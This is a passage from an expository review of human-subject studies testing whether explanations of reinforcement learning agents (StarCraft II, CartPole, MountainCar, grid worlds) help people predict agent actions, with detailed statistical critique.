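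CartPole also has only four state variables, all of them meaningful. Vos and Verwer chose their environments partly for this reason, since in a game that the agent sees as an image, each variable is a single pixel. Even when researchers extract better variables, the rules can be hard to use. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) gives a linear formula for one Ms. Pac-Man policy that adds eight weighted variables to a constant, with weights as small as 0.0000129. A person could calculate the result by hand with a calculator but would learn very little about the agent from doing so.

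The number of actions is only part of the problem. Vos and Verwer also trained trees for CartPoleSwingup, in which the pole starts by hanging down and the agent must first swing it up. This task has the same two actions and only one more state variable, but a near-optimal tree needs between 64 and 128 leaves, compared with four for CartPole. They concede that even their smaller tree, trained with a limit of 32 leaves, may be too large to interpret completely. A tracing test would barely reflect this increase in size, because finding the action in a balanced tree takes two comparisons with four leaves and six with 64. People might therefore still answer correctly about a policy that they could no longer understand as a whole.

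A readable version of an agent can also perform much worse than the original. When Silva and colleagues converted their trained CartPole tree into an ordinary one, the score fell only from 500 to 499.5. On LunarLander, the same conversion lowered the average score from 97.9 to −88, so people tracing the converted tree would have been predicting the actions of a policy that could no longer land the spacecraft reliably.

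## What did the StarCraft II studies ask, and what did they find?

StarCraft II is a real-time strategy game in which each player gathers resources, constructs buildings, trains an army and tries to destroy the opponent's base. Players see only part of the map at a time. An agent may build something that is useful only minutes later, whereas in CartPole it corrects the pole from one instant to the next. A viewer who asks why the StarCraft II agent did something can therefore get an answer about plans and goals.

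In *Strategic Tasks for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Pocius, Neal and Fern (2019) wrote that most existing tasks involved low-level control, with decisions too fine-grained to be much use for developing explanations, and that the existing strategic tasks were hard to simulate or intractable. They therefore built small, constrained games inside StarCraft II.

The agent in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* also played a reduced game. The full game's action space is very large, but this agent had only four actions: build a supply depot, build barracks, train an offensive unit and attack. Its nine state variables were the numbers of its workers, supply depots and barracks; the number, health and location of its fighting units; the enemy's location; and the numbers of enemy units and buildings destroyed. The agent still played a whole match against the game's built-in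 opponent.

### How the causal explanations work

The explanations come from an action influence model, the same kind of hand-drawn causal diagram that Madumal and colleagues used for CartPole. Each arrow in the diagram has an action attached to it. For example, the numbers of supply depots and barracks affect the number of fighting units only when the agent trains units. The arrows eventually lead to destroyed units and buildings, which earn the agent its reward.

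The program answers "why build a supply depot?" by following the arrows from the action to the reward. More depots allow more units, which can destroy more of the enemy. A long chain would overwhelm the reader, so the program gives only the first and last links, which are the action's immediate purpose and the final goal.

A "why not?" question requires a comparison with something that did not happen. In the paper's example, the agent builds a supply depot and a viewer asks why it did not build barracks. At that moment the agent has 12 workers, 1 supply depot, 2 barracks and 22 fighting units, and it has destroyed 10 enemy units and 7 buildings. The program then works through four steps:

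1. It traces the chain for the action the agent took, from supply depots to fighting units to destroyed units and buildings.
2. It traces the chain for the alternative, from barracks to fighting units to destroyed units and buildings.
3. It uses the learned equations to estimate the conditions under which barracks would have been the better choice. These match the current state except that the agent would have 3 supply depots instead of 1.
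4. It picks out the variable that differs and inserts it into a sentence template, together with the goal.

The resulting explanation is that building a supply depot is more desirable because it gives the agent more supply depots, and the goal is to destroy more units and buildings. The numbers 1 and 3 determine which variable the explanation mentions, but they don't appear in it. A viewer therefore learns that the agent is short of depots, but not that three would be enough, a fact that would help them predict what it does in a later scene.

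Like the prediction algorithm in the CartPole test, the explanation doesn't use the agent's Q-values or policy. It describes how the game works, on the assumption that the agent acts sensibly to reach its goal. This may be accurate enough for a competent agent, but the method has no obvious way to explain a blunder.

### The experiment with 120 people

The researchers recruited 120 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and divided them into four equal groups. The control group watched the agent without explanations. The second group received relevant-variable explanations, an older type that identifies a variable the action is likely to increase. The third received the causal explanations described above, which the researchers call abstract. The fourth received a detailed version that splits each action into smaller ones, so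 that building barracks becomes selecting a worker, a building type and a position.

The session lasted about 40 minutes. People first watched five clips to learn to tell the agent's actions apart, then had to identify an action in another clip before they could continue.

Participants then watched five 15-second clips from a 22-minute match, each with a written description of the scene. After each clip, people in the explanation groups could ask as many questions as they liked by choosing "why" or "why not" and one of the actions. In the causal groups, each answer was a sentence and the relevant part of the causal diagram. Participants rated the explanation after every clip.

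In the prediction test that followed, participants watched eight new 10-second clips. For each clip, they chose the agent's next action from a list of written descriptions or answered "I don't know". At the end, they rated their trust in the agent.

An earlier version of *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* reports that participants could still see the text of previous explanations during the test, so they did not have to rely on memory alone. Participants also stated their confidence in each prediction and gave a reason for it, as Hoffman and colleagues recommend. The researchers used the reasons to exclude careless participants, but they report no analysis of what people wrote or of how confidence related to accuracy. Those analyses would have given the best evidence of whether people had reasoned from the causal chains.

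People saw the four familiar clips before the four novel ones, which required them to combine causal chains. They did only slightly worse on the novel clips, which suggests they could apply what they had learned to new behaviour. But practice and tiredness could also have affected the later answers, so the size of the drop is hard to interpret.

### How much better did people predict?

Participants scored two points for a correct prediction and one for "I don't know", up to a maximum of 16. The researchers also recalculated the scores with no points for "I don't know". The last two columns of the table show the average number of correct answers, based on these recalculated scores.

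| Group | Average score out of 16 | Average with no points for "I don't know" | Correct answers out of 8 | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract causal | 10.90 | 10.90 | 5.45 | 68% |
| Detailed causal | 10.20 | 10.10 | 5.05 | 63% |
| Relevant-variable | 8.97 | 8.93 | 4.47 | 56% |
| No explanation | 8.53 | 8.47 | 4.24 | 53% |

The averages barely change under the stricter rule, so people can have chosen "I don't know" only a few times in 960 predictions. Participants evidently preferred to guess, even though the scoring rule rewarded caution. In practice, two points on this scale therefore equal one more correct answer.

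The researchers tested the differences with an analysis of variance, which compares the variation between groups with the variation within them. The result was significant (p = 0.003), so at least some of the groups differed. They then compared the groups in pairs using Tukey's method, which adjusts for the greater risk of a false positive when making six comparisons.

| Comparison | Difference in points | 95% interval | p-value |
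|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract causal over none | 2.40 | 0.53 to 4.27 | 0.006 |
| Abstract causal over relevant-variable | 1.97 | 0.10 to 3.83 | 0.034 |
| Detailed causal over none | 1.67 | −0.20 to 3.53 | 0.097 |
| Detailed causal over relevant-variable | 1.23 | −0.63 to 3.10 | 0.316 |
| Abstract causal over detailed causal | 0.73 | −1.13 to 2.60 | 0.735 |
| Relevant-variable over none | 0.43 | −1.43 to 2.30 | 0.930 |

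The paper's text lists the two significant p-values in the opposite order from the table, which would make 0.006 the value for the comparison with relevant-variable explanations. The table is almost certainly right, because when groups are the same size, the larger difference should have the smaller p-value.

The gain of 2.4 points over the control group is about 1.2 more correct answers out of eight. The interval is wide, so the true gain could be anywhere from a quarter of a question to two questions. The intervals imply that individual scores within a group had a standard deviation of about 2.8 points, which makes the gain close to 0.9 standard deviations. Psychologists would usually call that a large effect. People with the best explanations still got about one in three predictions wrong.

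The difference between the abstract and detailed versions was not significant, so the study doesn't show that extra detail does harm, but it also gives no sign that detail helps. The relevant-variable explanations were barely better than no explanation, perhaps because a person can know that an action increases a variable without knowing when the agent will act to increase it.

It is harder to say which feature of the causal explanations made the difference. They state both a goal and an immediate effect, while the relevant-variable sentences state only an effect. A group given the agent's goal without a causal chain would have helped to separate the two. The researchers also found no correlation in the abstract causal group between the number of questions people asked and their scores (p = 0.33). If explanations improve prediction, people who read more of them might be expected to do better,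 but the most confused people may also have asked the most questions.

### How many actions could people choose from?

How to interpret the control group's result depends on the chance level, which the paper leaves unclear. The published version describes three selections and says that the options included "I don't know". If people chose between two actions and "I don't know", someone who always guessed an action would be right 50% of the time. The control group was right 53% of the time, or in about 127 of 240 predictions, compared with 120 expected from guessing. On this reading, watching the agent barely helped people predict its actions.

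If participants chose among three actions, with "I don't know" as a fourth option, guessing among the actions would be right 33% of the time, giving 80 correct answers on average. In that case, the control group did far better than chance without any explanation, perhaps because participants learned from watching the clips or used general knowledge of war games.

Three actions is the more likely reading of the earlier version, since it describes three selections and then mentions "I don't know" as a further option. *Explainable Agency in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Madumal, 2020), a short summary of the doctoral research behind the study, does not give the number. The groups differ by 1.2 answers on either reading. If there were two actions, the explanations would account for nearly everything that participants knew about the agent's next move, whereas if there were three, the explanations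 would have added to a fair understanding that participants already had.

### Better predictions without more trust

People in the abstract causal group rated their explanations significantly higher than the relevant-variable group rated theirs for being complete, sufficiently detailed and satisfying, by 0.74 to 1.01 points on a five-point scale. Their ratings for understanding were not significantly higher than those of the relevant-variable group (a difference of 0.40, p = 0.316) or the control group (0.33, p = 0.497).

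People who predicted the agent better did not clearly feel that they understood it better, so a researcher who had asked only about understanding would have missed the improvement in prediction. The Social Security experiment by Shymanski and colleagues found a stronger mismatch in the other direction, with empty explanations satisfying people without improving their decisions.

The researchers also expected better understanding to promote trust. They asked whether people found the agent predictable, reliable and safe and whether they had confidence in it, but found no significant differences between groups. They suggest that trust may require more interaction, or that the agent may not be a trustworthy player. Trust is an awkward measure of an explanation's success because a good explanation could rightly lower people's trust in a weak player.

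### How people explain the agent themselves

In a follow-up, *Distal Explanations for Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020) looked for explanations closer to the ones people give. They began with a small formative study to inform the design of a new method. Thirty people watched StarCraft II agents and received causal explanations, relevant-variable explanations or none. They then saw new behaviour in eight rounds and explained it in their own words, giving the researchers 240 explanations to analyse.

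The researchers sorted the content of participants' explanations into nine categories. Participants referred most often to the agent's actions and to features of the situation, followed by future actions. For example, one participant wrote that the AI would want barracks so that it could then train soldiers for attacks. All three groups used causal language, including the group that had received no explanations.

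The researchers connect these answers with opportunity chains, a concept from social psychology in which one event enables another, which then causes the outcome. In their example, a storm leaves water on the ground, which turns to ice the next day and makes someone slip. In the participant's explanation, barracks make it possible to train soldiers, and the soldiers make an attack possible.

The study suggests that non-experts find it natural to explain the agent's actions by what those actions make possible. The earlier causal explanations mostly left out this information.

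### Adding the next step to the explanation

The new explanations include a distal action, a later action that depends on the current one. A small neural network predicts this action from the agent's recent states and actions. The researchers also replaced the equations with a decision tree fitted to the agent's choices, so the explanations draw on a copy of the policy as well as the causal diagram.

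Suppose the agent trains a marine and a viewer asks why it did not build barracks. Under the earlier method, the answer would be that training a marine is more desirable because it provides more units, which serve the goal of destroying the enemy. The new method's answer would add that the agent has fewer units than the optimal number, 18, and that training a marine will enable an attack.

Viewers can use the number to predict roughly when the agent will stop training, and the distal action to predict what it will do afterwards. Because the researchers introduced both together, the experiment can't show which one helped. The explanation also comes close to stating the kind of answer that participants have to give in the test. A useful comparison would have been a group that read only "the agent will attack later", with no reasons.

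The researchers kept the decision trees small by limiting them to as many leaves as the agent had actions. For the StarCraft II match, this meant four leaves and at most three comparisons per prediction. In computer tests, the tree predicted 97.4% of the agent's actions, compared with 94.7% for the best version of the earlier equations and 86.0% for a tree with no limit on its leaves.

The accuracy of such a small tree shows that, although StarCraft II is a complicated game, someone who knew the values at which this agent switched between its four actions could have predicted almost everything it did. In that respect, the agent resembles the CartPole policy that Vos and Verwer described with a four-leaf tree. The task was difficult for participants because they had to work out those values from short videos and a few sentences.

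### The experiment with 90 people

The main study used three scenarios. The adversarial scenario was the reduced match from the earlier study, with the same four actions. In the rescue scenario, an agent with five actions had to find a missing unit and carry it home by air while avoiding or destroying enemies. In the collaborative scenario, the agent and the participant controlled separate parts of the map and had to complete a series of buildings needed for an elite unit. The participant then had to transport that unit to a base.

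Each participant went through all three scenarios in random order, with a different one of the three conditions in each. For example, one person might see the match without explanations, the rescue with causal explanations and the joint building task with distal ones. The researchers excluded 16 people for failing a test of the agent's actions, rushing or giving meaningless reasons, which left 90 participants.

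In each scenario, people watched four clips and could ask "why" and "why not" questions. They then answered one question about each of four new clips. The options were three actions and "I don't know", so someone who always picked an action at random would be right about 33% of the time. Thirty people answered four questions each, giving 120 answers for every combination of scenario and condition.

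| Scenario | No explanation | Causal explanations | Distal explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 46 correct (38%) | 64 correct (53%) | 72 correct (60%) |
| Rescue | 75 correct (63%) | 86 correct (72%) | 97 correct (81%) |
| Collaborative | 56 correct (47%) | 61 correct (51%) | 98 correct (82%) |

These percentages are out of 120, but the researchers list only 116 answers for causal explanations in the adversarial scenario and 112 for no explanation in the collaborative one. Using those totals instead would raise the two percentages to 55% and 50%, which would not change the overall pattern.

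Distal explanations did significantly better than no explanation in every scenario, but significantly better than causal explanations only in the collaborative one, where the difference was 31 percentage points. In the other two scenarios, the differences were 7 and 9 points, which could be due to chance.

The most striking result came from the collaborative scenario, where participants were asked what they themselves would do next, not what the agent would do. The correct answer was the action that would best support the agent. This may be a better test of whether an explanation is useful to a teammate, and being able to predict the agent should help, but participants also need to know how to play their own part. In the two scenarios where participants predicted the agent's next action, the combined scores were 50% without explanations, 63% with causal explanations and 70% with distal ones.

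The researchers say more work is needed to find out why distal explanations helped so much with collaboration. One plausible reason is that the task consisted of putting up buildings in the right order, so participants mostly needed to know what each building enables, and the distal explanations gave that information directly.

Common sense influenced predictions in the rescue scenario. People given no explanation were right 63% of the time, nearly twice the chance level. The researchers acknowledge that participants may have known what to expect of a rescue mission or a battle. Experience with StarCraft II seems to have mattered less. Neither this study nor the earlier one found a significant correlation between self-rated experience and scores. Most participants had little experience, with an average rating of 1.47 out of 5 in the follow-up and 2.02 in the earlier study.

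### Did the earlier result hold up?

The adversarial scenario partly repeats the first experiment, using the same reduced game and the same two conditions, causal explanations and no explanations. Causal explanations raised accuracy from 53% to 68% in the first study and from 38% to 53% in the follow-up. The gain was 15 percentage points both times, which is good evidence that the effect is real.

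Whether the effect is statistically significant in the follow-up depends on the test. The researchers first compared proportions and got p = 0.019. That test treats the 120 answers in each condition as independent, although they came from 30 people who answered four questions each. A person who has misunderstood the agent may well get several questions wrong, so 120 such answers provide less information than answers from 120 people. The researchers also ran t-tests on the scores, which gave p = 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. With only four questions per person, the follow-up was poorly suited to confirming an effect of this size.

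The follow-up also leaves unclear how many actions the first study offered. It offered three actions and "I don't know", so the first study may have done the same. But the follow-up's control group did only slightly better than chance in the adversarial scenario, with 46 correct answers when guessing would produce 40. If the first study offered three actions, its control group did much better than the follow-up's on nearly the same task, at 53% against 38%. If it offered two, both control groups were close to guessing. Different clips could explain the gap, so the chance level in the first study remains uncertain.

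In the follow-up, participants' ratings matched their prediction scores more closely. In the collaborative scenario, 42% of ratings for understanding were the maximum of 5 with distal explanations, compared with 19% with causal ones. Ratings for completeness, detail and satisfaction rose by similar amounts. In the rescue scenario none of the ratings differed significantly, and in the adversarial scenario only the rating for sufficient detail did. Madumal and colleagues suggest that people rate an explanation highly when they feel that they understand the agent. That would fit the collaborative results, where prediction improved enough for participants to notice. In the first experiment, participants answered only about one more question in eight correctly, so they would have had little reason to feel that they understood the agent better.

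Both methods need someone to draw the causal diagram by hand. This is manageable with nine variables and four actions, and the researchers note that the diagrams are easy to check against data. They concede that drawing them by hand may not be feasible in larger domains. The experiments show that causal explanations can help people predict an agent in a game small enough to diagram. Neither experiment tested whether the same method could produce useful explanations for an agent playing the full game.

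## What have prediction studies found in other games and simulations?

In the StarCraft II experiments, people studied the explanations first and took a test afterwards. In the predict-then-see study by Anderson and colleagues, people saw an explanation after each of the 14 predictions. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) later described this experiment more fully. The experiment tested two displays, separately and together, and people who had both didn't always predict better than people who had neither.

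### A tank, four quadrants and 14 decisions

The researchers built a small strategy game so that all participants would consider the same decisions. The agent controls a tank in the middle of a map whose four quadrants contain friendly and enemy forts, towns, cities and tanks. At each decision, it has to attack one of them. It gains points for damaging or destroying enemies and loses points when it or its friends are damaged. Its first attack, for example, earned 21 points for damage and 100 for destroying the target. The tank then moves to a new map with whatever health it has left, and the game ends when it dies. The 14 decisions came from four games.

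Participants clicked on the object they expected the agent to attack and wrote down why. Random guessing among the four quadrants would be right 25% of the time, but participants who assumed the agent would not attack its friends could often narrow the choice. At the fifth decision, the map had only one enemy, and nearly everyone predicted correctly.

The 124 participants came to a laboratory at Oregon State University for about two hours. After a 20-minute tutorial, they had 12 minutes for the first decision and 8 minutes for each of the others. They were split into four groups of about 31 people. One group saw reward bars, one saw saliency maps, one saw both, and a control group saw only the agent's actions and their results. The researchers randomly assigned each session to a group, so people who attended together saw the same display.

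### How the two displays work

The reward bars use reward decomposition, the method that Septon and colleagues applied to the motorway agent. The agent here has six kinds of reward, for damaging and for destroying enemy forts, friendly forts, and towns or cities. Each attack has one bar for each kind of reward, so four possible attacks produce 24 bars. The agent chooses the attack whose bars have the highest total. In an invented example, attacking a large fort has bars of +60 and +25 for harming enemy forts and −40 for harming friendly forts, a total of 45. The corresponding bars for attacking a small fort are +50, +10 and −5, a total of 55. The agent attacks the small fort, and the viewer can see from the bars that it rejected the large one because of the expected harm to friendly forts.

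A saliency map concerns what the agent takes into account. The program calculates it in three steps:

1. It changes one property of one object on the map, for instance by turning a friend into an enemy or by raising and lowering the object's health by 30%.
2. It gives the altered scene to the agent's neural network and calculates the Q-value again.
3. It takes the absolute difference between the new Q-value and the old one. The larger the difference, the brighter the object appears.

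Separate maps cover health, size, friend or enemy, city or fort, and tank or not. The researchers told participants that the maps were "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall". The calculation drops the sign of the difference, so a viewer who sees a bright fort on the health map can tell that the fort's health affects the agent's choice, but not whether the agent favors strong or weak targets.

### Better descriptions of the agent

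At the end of the session, participants described the agent's method in their own words. For full marks, they had to say that the agent acts consistently, tries to maximise its score, attacks enemies rather than friends, and prefers large, healthy targets. The researchers gave a little extra credit for finer insights and took marks off for misconceptions.

Only the group that saw both saliency maps and reward bars scored significantly higher than the control group (p = 0.005). The gap was about 23 points out of 100, inferred from the reported sums of squares. When the researchers pooled the groups, people who had seen reward bars did significantly better than people who hadn't (p = 0.012), while the benefit of saliency maps was less certain (p = 0.086).

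The reward bars also exposed a flaw in the agent. During training, it had sometimes attacked at random, even hitting its own side. The trained agent no longer did this, but its Q-values still included penalties for such accidents. Eight participants noticed this "paranoia", all of whom had seen reward bars. Saliency maps seem to have helped people notice that the tank behaved differently when it was about to die. Ten of the 15 people who mentioned this had seen the maps.

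Experience with strategy games was associated with better descriptions in the control group (r = 0.44) but not in the group with both displays (r = −0.19). Perhaps the displays gave novices information that experienced players could work out for themselves.

### Uneven predictions

No group predicted best throughout, and no group clearly improved with practice. Accuracy depended far more on the decision than on the display.

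| Decisions | What happened | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 5 and 13 | Easy choices, such as a map with a single enemy | At least 75% of the control group were right |
| 6, 9 and 11 | At decision 6, for example, the agent attacked the enemy with the lowest health | The control group did best and the group with both displays did worst |
| 10 and 12 | The agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies | No group did better than 25% |
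| 4 and 7 | The agent ignored an enemy tank that was threatening a friend | No group did better than 25%, but the two groups with reward bars did best |

The decisions about enemy tanks are the best evidence that an explanation helped people predict. The agent ignored enemy tanks unless there was no other enemy, and none of the six reward types concerned harm to them, but most participants expected the agent to defend its friends. The two groups with reward bars did best at all three of these decisions. The evidence is still thin, because only 19 people were right at the fourth decision, and 13 of them had seen the bars. Since half of all participants had seen the bars, chance alone would produce a split at least that favourable to the bars about one time in 12.

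The poor predictions from the group with both displays also call for caution. If all four groups had been equally good, each would have come last at three or four of the 14 decisions by chance, and this group came last at three. The control group came first at the same three decisions, which is more suggestive, but Anderson and colleagues report no significance test for this pattern.

They attribute it to an excess of information, and quote two participants on the sixth decision. One, from the control group, correctly expected the agent to attack the enemy with the lowest health. The other, who had seen both displays, predicted wrongly after considering the agent's own health, which objects were enemies, and the agent's tendency to attack enemies with more health. The agent did have this tendency, and participants earned marks for mentioning it in their written descriptions. The second participant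 may therefore have been misled by a sound general rule that didn't hold in this case, rather than by too much information.

### The cost of more information

Participants rated the task's mental demand on the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire that also covers demands such as time pressure. People who saw reward bars reported more mental demand than people who saw only saliency maps (p = 0.007, a difference of about half a standard deviation).

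The researchers calculated how much time pressure to expect if the demands of the two displays added up, by taking the control group's average and adding the extra pressure that each display caused on its own. People with both displays reported significantly more pressure than this sum. They also took longer at every decision than the corresponding sum of times, and they ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups together.

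The comparison isn't quite fair to the combined display. People who had only saliency maps saw one row, for the action the agent chose, while people with both displays could look through four. Some of the extra time and pressure may have come from the additional maps rather than from combining two types of explanation. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend letting people call up explanations when they want them.

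People's written reasons suggest that they used the bars much more than the maps. Some predicted the agent's action by imagining what the next explanation would look like, such as which target would have the tallest bar. Over the 14 decisions, people did this an average of 3.5 times with bars alone, 3.3 times with both displays, and once with maps alone. In the group with both displays, 91% of these imagined explanations involved only the bars. People with bars alone also referred to the current scene less often than the other groups, so the bars may have distracted them from useful evidence on the game map.

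### Explanations that people can consult while they answer

In several other studies, participants could see the explanation while they made their predictions. These studies are more like the tracing studies in CartPole, and their results depend a lot on how quickly a reader can find the relevant part of the explanation.

A policy graph is a flow chart of an agent's behaviour. Each node represents a group of similar states, and the arrows show which actions the agent takes there and where they are likely to lead. *CAPS* (McCalmone, Le and colleagues, 2022) generated such graphs from fewer than 500 recorded steps. The program groups the states automatically, then labels each group with user-supplied phrases such as "high up on the left slope" or "moving left quickly". It also chooses the graph's size, since a larger graph follows the policy more closely but is harder to read.

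The researchers tested the graphs in MountainCar, where the agent has to rock a weak car back and forth to build up speed. They recruited 120 online workers and collected 163 sets of answers. Each person saw a still picture of the car and chose the node that matched the situation. The researchers then revealed the correct node and asked what the agent would probably do next. They compared their graph with two older types, one without descriptions and one with pictures in place of words.

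| Explanation | Sets of answers | Correct node | Correct action | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | Not asked | 3% | Not asked |
| Graph without descriptions | 39 | 3% | 28% | 3% |
| Graph with pictures | 45 | 42% | 47% | 16% |
| CAPS graph with labels | 46 | 78% | 87% | 70% |

Over all the answers, the comparison is 70% against 16% for the next best graph, a large and statistically significant difference. The paper's summary gives a larger gap, 80% against 10%, but those figures cover only the 20 people in each group who took the longest.

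Without a graph, only one answer in 33 was correct, although random guessing among the car's three actions would be right about a third of the time. People evidently had a firm but wrong idea of what the car should do. McCalmone and colleagues chose this environment because the agent's actions can surprise a layperson, and they picked the three test pictures by hand. An explanation has more room to help than usual when intuition is this misleading.

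The labels seem to have helped mainly by making the right node easy to find. Of the 36 people who found it on the CAPS graph, 32 also named the correct action, which they could read from the arrows. The test therefore shows that people could read the graph, but not whether they could predict the car's actions without it. The agent also chose its actions partly at random at the bottom of the valley, so in one of the three pictures even someone who read the graph perfectly could name only the most likely action.

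A graph can also be easy to read but misdescribe the agent. *ATA* (2025) addresses this by training the agent on groups of states from the start, then arranging the groups so that all states in a group lead to the same action. The resulting graphs matched the agents' actions up to 26.63% better than earlier methods, and people's predictions improved by 35.7% on average. The second figure is hard to interpret without the starting accuracy, because it could be a relative gain, such as a rise from 40% to 54%, or a gain in percentage points, such as a rise from 60% to 96%.

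*Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu, 2022) explains an agent's behavior by its intermediate goals. Its method, SSX, finds the most probable path between each pair of states under the agent's policy. It groups states connected by probable paths, then looks in each group for "strategic states" that many paths pass through on their way out. In a grid with four rooms, the groups roughly matched the rooms and the strategic states were the doors. A viewer can then see the agent as heading for a door, without following every step.

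The human test used a small version of Pac-Man with two agents, one trained to eat all the food and the other to hunt the ghost. Participants looked at an explanation and chose "Eat", "Hunt" or "Unclear". Like the goal-identification study by Towers and colleagues, this tests whether people can recognise an agent's aim, and a person could pass it without being able to predict any of the agent's moves. The researchers analysed 32 responses, each with ten questions about SSX and ten about a rival method that summarises the policy as a decision tree.

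People were significantly more accurate with SSX (p = 0.01). They chose "Unclear" for fewer than 5% of the SSX explanations, compared with more than 25% of the others. If "Unclear" counted as a wrong answer, that difference could account for part of the gain in accuracy. A guess between two policies is right half the time, so changing 20% of all answers from "Unclear" to a guess would add about ten percentage points, even if people had learned nothing more. The study had no group without explanations.

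Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024), in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, varied the format of an explanation but not its content. Their agent drove a car on a three-lane motorway, following a decision tree three levels deep. People received this policy as a tree diagram, a paragraph of text, simplified and indented text, or a short program made of if-then statements. All four described the policy exactly, so trusting the explanation could not lead anyone to a wrong prediction.

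The 231 participants watched four eight-second clips and chose the car's next set of actions from five options, including "none of the above". They then repeated the task with the explanation. After adjusting for first-round scores, people with the tree got about 1.3 more of the four questions right than people with simplified text, and 1.1 more than people with the ordinary paragraph. Every group had the same facts and the same chance to practise.

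Tambwekar and Gombolay also calculated a score that takes confidence into account. A correct answer adds between 0.2 and 1 point, depending on how confident the person is, and a wrong answer subtracts the same amount. The final score is the second-round total minus the first-round total. People gained about 2.5 points more from the tree and about 1.4 points more from the program than from simplified text, and both differences were significant.

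People rated the simplified text as significantly more useful than the tree, although they predicted much better with the tree. A sentence may feel easy to understand but still be slow to search for the one condition that applies. People also rated the program as harder to use than every other format.

In Zhang and colleagues' study of language-model explanations, people predicted an agent's decision before and after reading an explanation. Each explanation described that same decision, so a better second prediction would show that people could draw the right conclusion from the explanation, but not that they could predict the agent in a new situation.

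### Explanations that people have to remember

Two studies required people to apply what they learned in one situation to another. In Gajcin and Dusparic's study of RACCER, the agent has to shoot a dragon on a five-by-five grid. It needs a clear line of fire and can walk around trees and walls or chop them down. The explanations were counterfactual states, altered scenes in which the agent would have acted differently. If the agent moved up, for example, the participant might see one scene in which it would have chopped and another in which it would have shot.

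An altered scene can look very similar to the original but be impossible for the agent to reach. RACCER therefore searches through sequences of actions and favors scenes that the agent can reach in a few steps, through actions that are likely under its policy, and where it will probably take the alternative action. The rival method, GANterfactual-RL, generates altered scenes directly.

Participants studied ten states, then predicted the agent's action in ten others without any explanations, and did the same for a second agent. With six possible actions, random guessing would be right about 17% of the time. The 63 people who had seen RACCER's scenes were right 76.2% of the time, compared with 70.9% for the 58 who had seen the rival method's. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.019, one-sided) but amounts to only about one more correct answer in 20. The study had no control group,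 so it doesn't measure how much either method helped.

One of the two agents walked around walls to save costs, and the other chopped through them to save time. Gajcin and Dusparic asked participants which agent they would choose to keep costs low, and which to finish quickly. People who had seen RACCER's explanations chose correctly 53.2% of the time and the others 58.6%, neither much better than the 50% expected from guessing. Participants could predict about three in four actions but missed the main difference between the agents. Perhaps both agents would have done the same thing in most of the test states.

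Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, compare the path the agent takes with the path the user expected. To do this, they train an extra model alongside the agent for each source of reward, such as the goal or a dangerous object. Each model learns a quantity much like a Q-value:

U(s, a) = |r| + γ max U(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward from that one source, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. U does not depend on whether the reward is good or bad, so it measures how strongly the source affects a state. The program then averages U along each path and describes the difference in words. In one explanation, the agent going down would "pass through regions influenced by the dangerous blue obstacles".

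The researchers tested this in MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds, with 81 people. In each of three episodes, participants predicted whether the agent would go up or down to reach a green square. They were not told which of the coloured shapes in the grid were dangerous. The first prediction was always wrong, because the program set which shape was dangerous only after the participant answered. Participants then saw the correct answer, with or without an explanation, and the dangerous shape stayed the same for the other two episodes.

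| Explanation | Second episode | Third episode | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison of the two paths | 90.5% | 95.2% | 85.7% |
| Average Q-value of each path | 81.0% | 81.0% | 66.7% |
| Heat map of the agent's values | 79.0% | 79.0% | 63.2% |
| None | 75.0% | 70.0% | 55.0% |

Someone guessing at random would get both right 25% of the time. The comparison of paths was significantly better than no explanation. It was not significantly better than the Q-values or the heat map, but that is unsurprising with about 20 people in each group.

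This test rather favours the new method. To predict the agent, participants mainly needed to know which shape was dangerous, and the explanation could give them that information directly. A person who read that the average Q-value was 9.84 for going up and 9.66 for going down learned which path was better, but not why. The reasons participants wrote for their predictions are consistent with this interpretation. Of the people who saw the comparison of paths, 71% based their predictions on the kinds of information it contained, compared with 28% for Q-values and 21% for heat maps. Most of the others relied on what they had seen the agent do before.

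Alabdulkarim and colleagues also found that the extra models correctly predicted the agent's actions 72% of the time overall and 83% of the time in states where at least one source of reward had a strong influence. An explanation could therefore be clear and persuasive even when the agent is following a different preference from the one described.

The researchers used Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft, as a harder setting. The agent, called the Digger, has to gather materials and make tools in the right order until it can mine a diamond. It earns rewards for digging and loses points for distractions such as making weapons. Averaging over the whole path would blur many influences together, so the explanations focus on the action in question and the five steps after it, and mention only the strongest influences. Viewers have to keep track of several changing purposes, whereas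 in MiniGrid they needed little more than one fact about one shape.

### Comparing the studies

The table leaves out *ATA* and the study of language-model explanations, whose gains can't be set out in the same way.

| Study | What people predicted | Options | When the explanation was available | People | Main result | Comparison without explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues | Next target | 4 | After each answer | 124 | No display was best throughout | Separate group |
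| McCalmone and colleagues | Node and next action | Several nodes, 3 actions | While answering | 120 | Both correct: 70% with labels, 16% with pictures | Separate group, action only |
| Luss and colleagues | Which of two policies | 2, plus "Unclear" | While answering | 32 responses | Intermediate goals beat a decision tree | None |
| Tambwekar and Gombolay | Next set of actions | 5 | While answering, in the second round | 231 | Tree beat text by more than 1 question in 4 | Same people, first round |
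| Gajcin and Dusparic | Next action | 6 | Before the test only | 121 | 76.2% against 70.9% for a rival method | None |
| Alabdulkarim and colleagues | Up or down | 2 | After each answer | 81 | Both correct: 85.7% against 55.0% with none | Separate group |

Explanations helped most when the agent did something people didn't expect. Reward bars helped people predict the tank's action when it did not help its allies, and policy graphs helped most in MountainCar, where people who saw no explanation were almost always wrong. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern when GPT-4 made the predictions, so the measured benefit of an explanation depends heavily on which states are tested.

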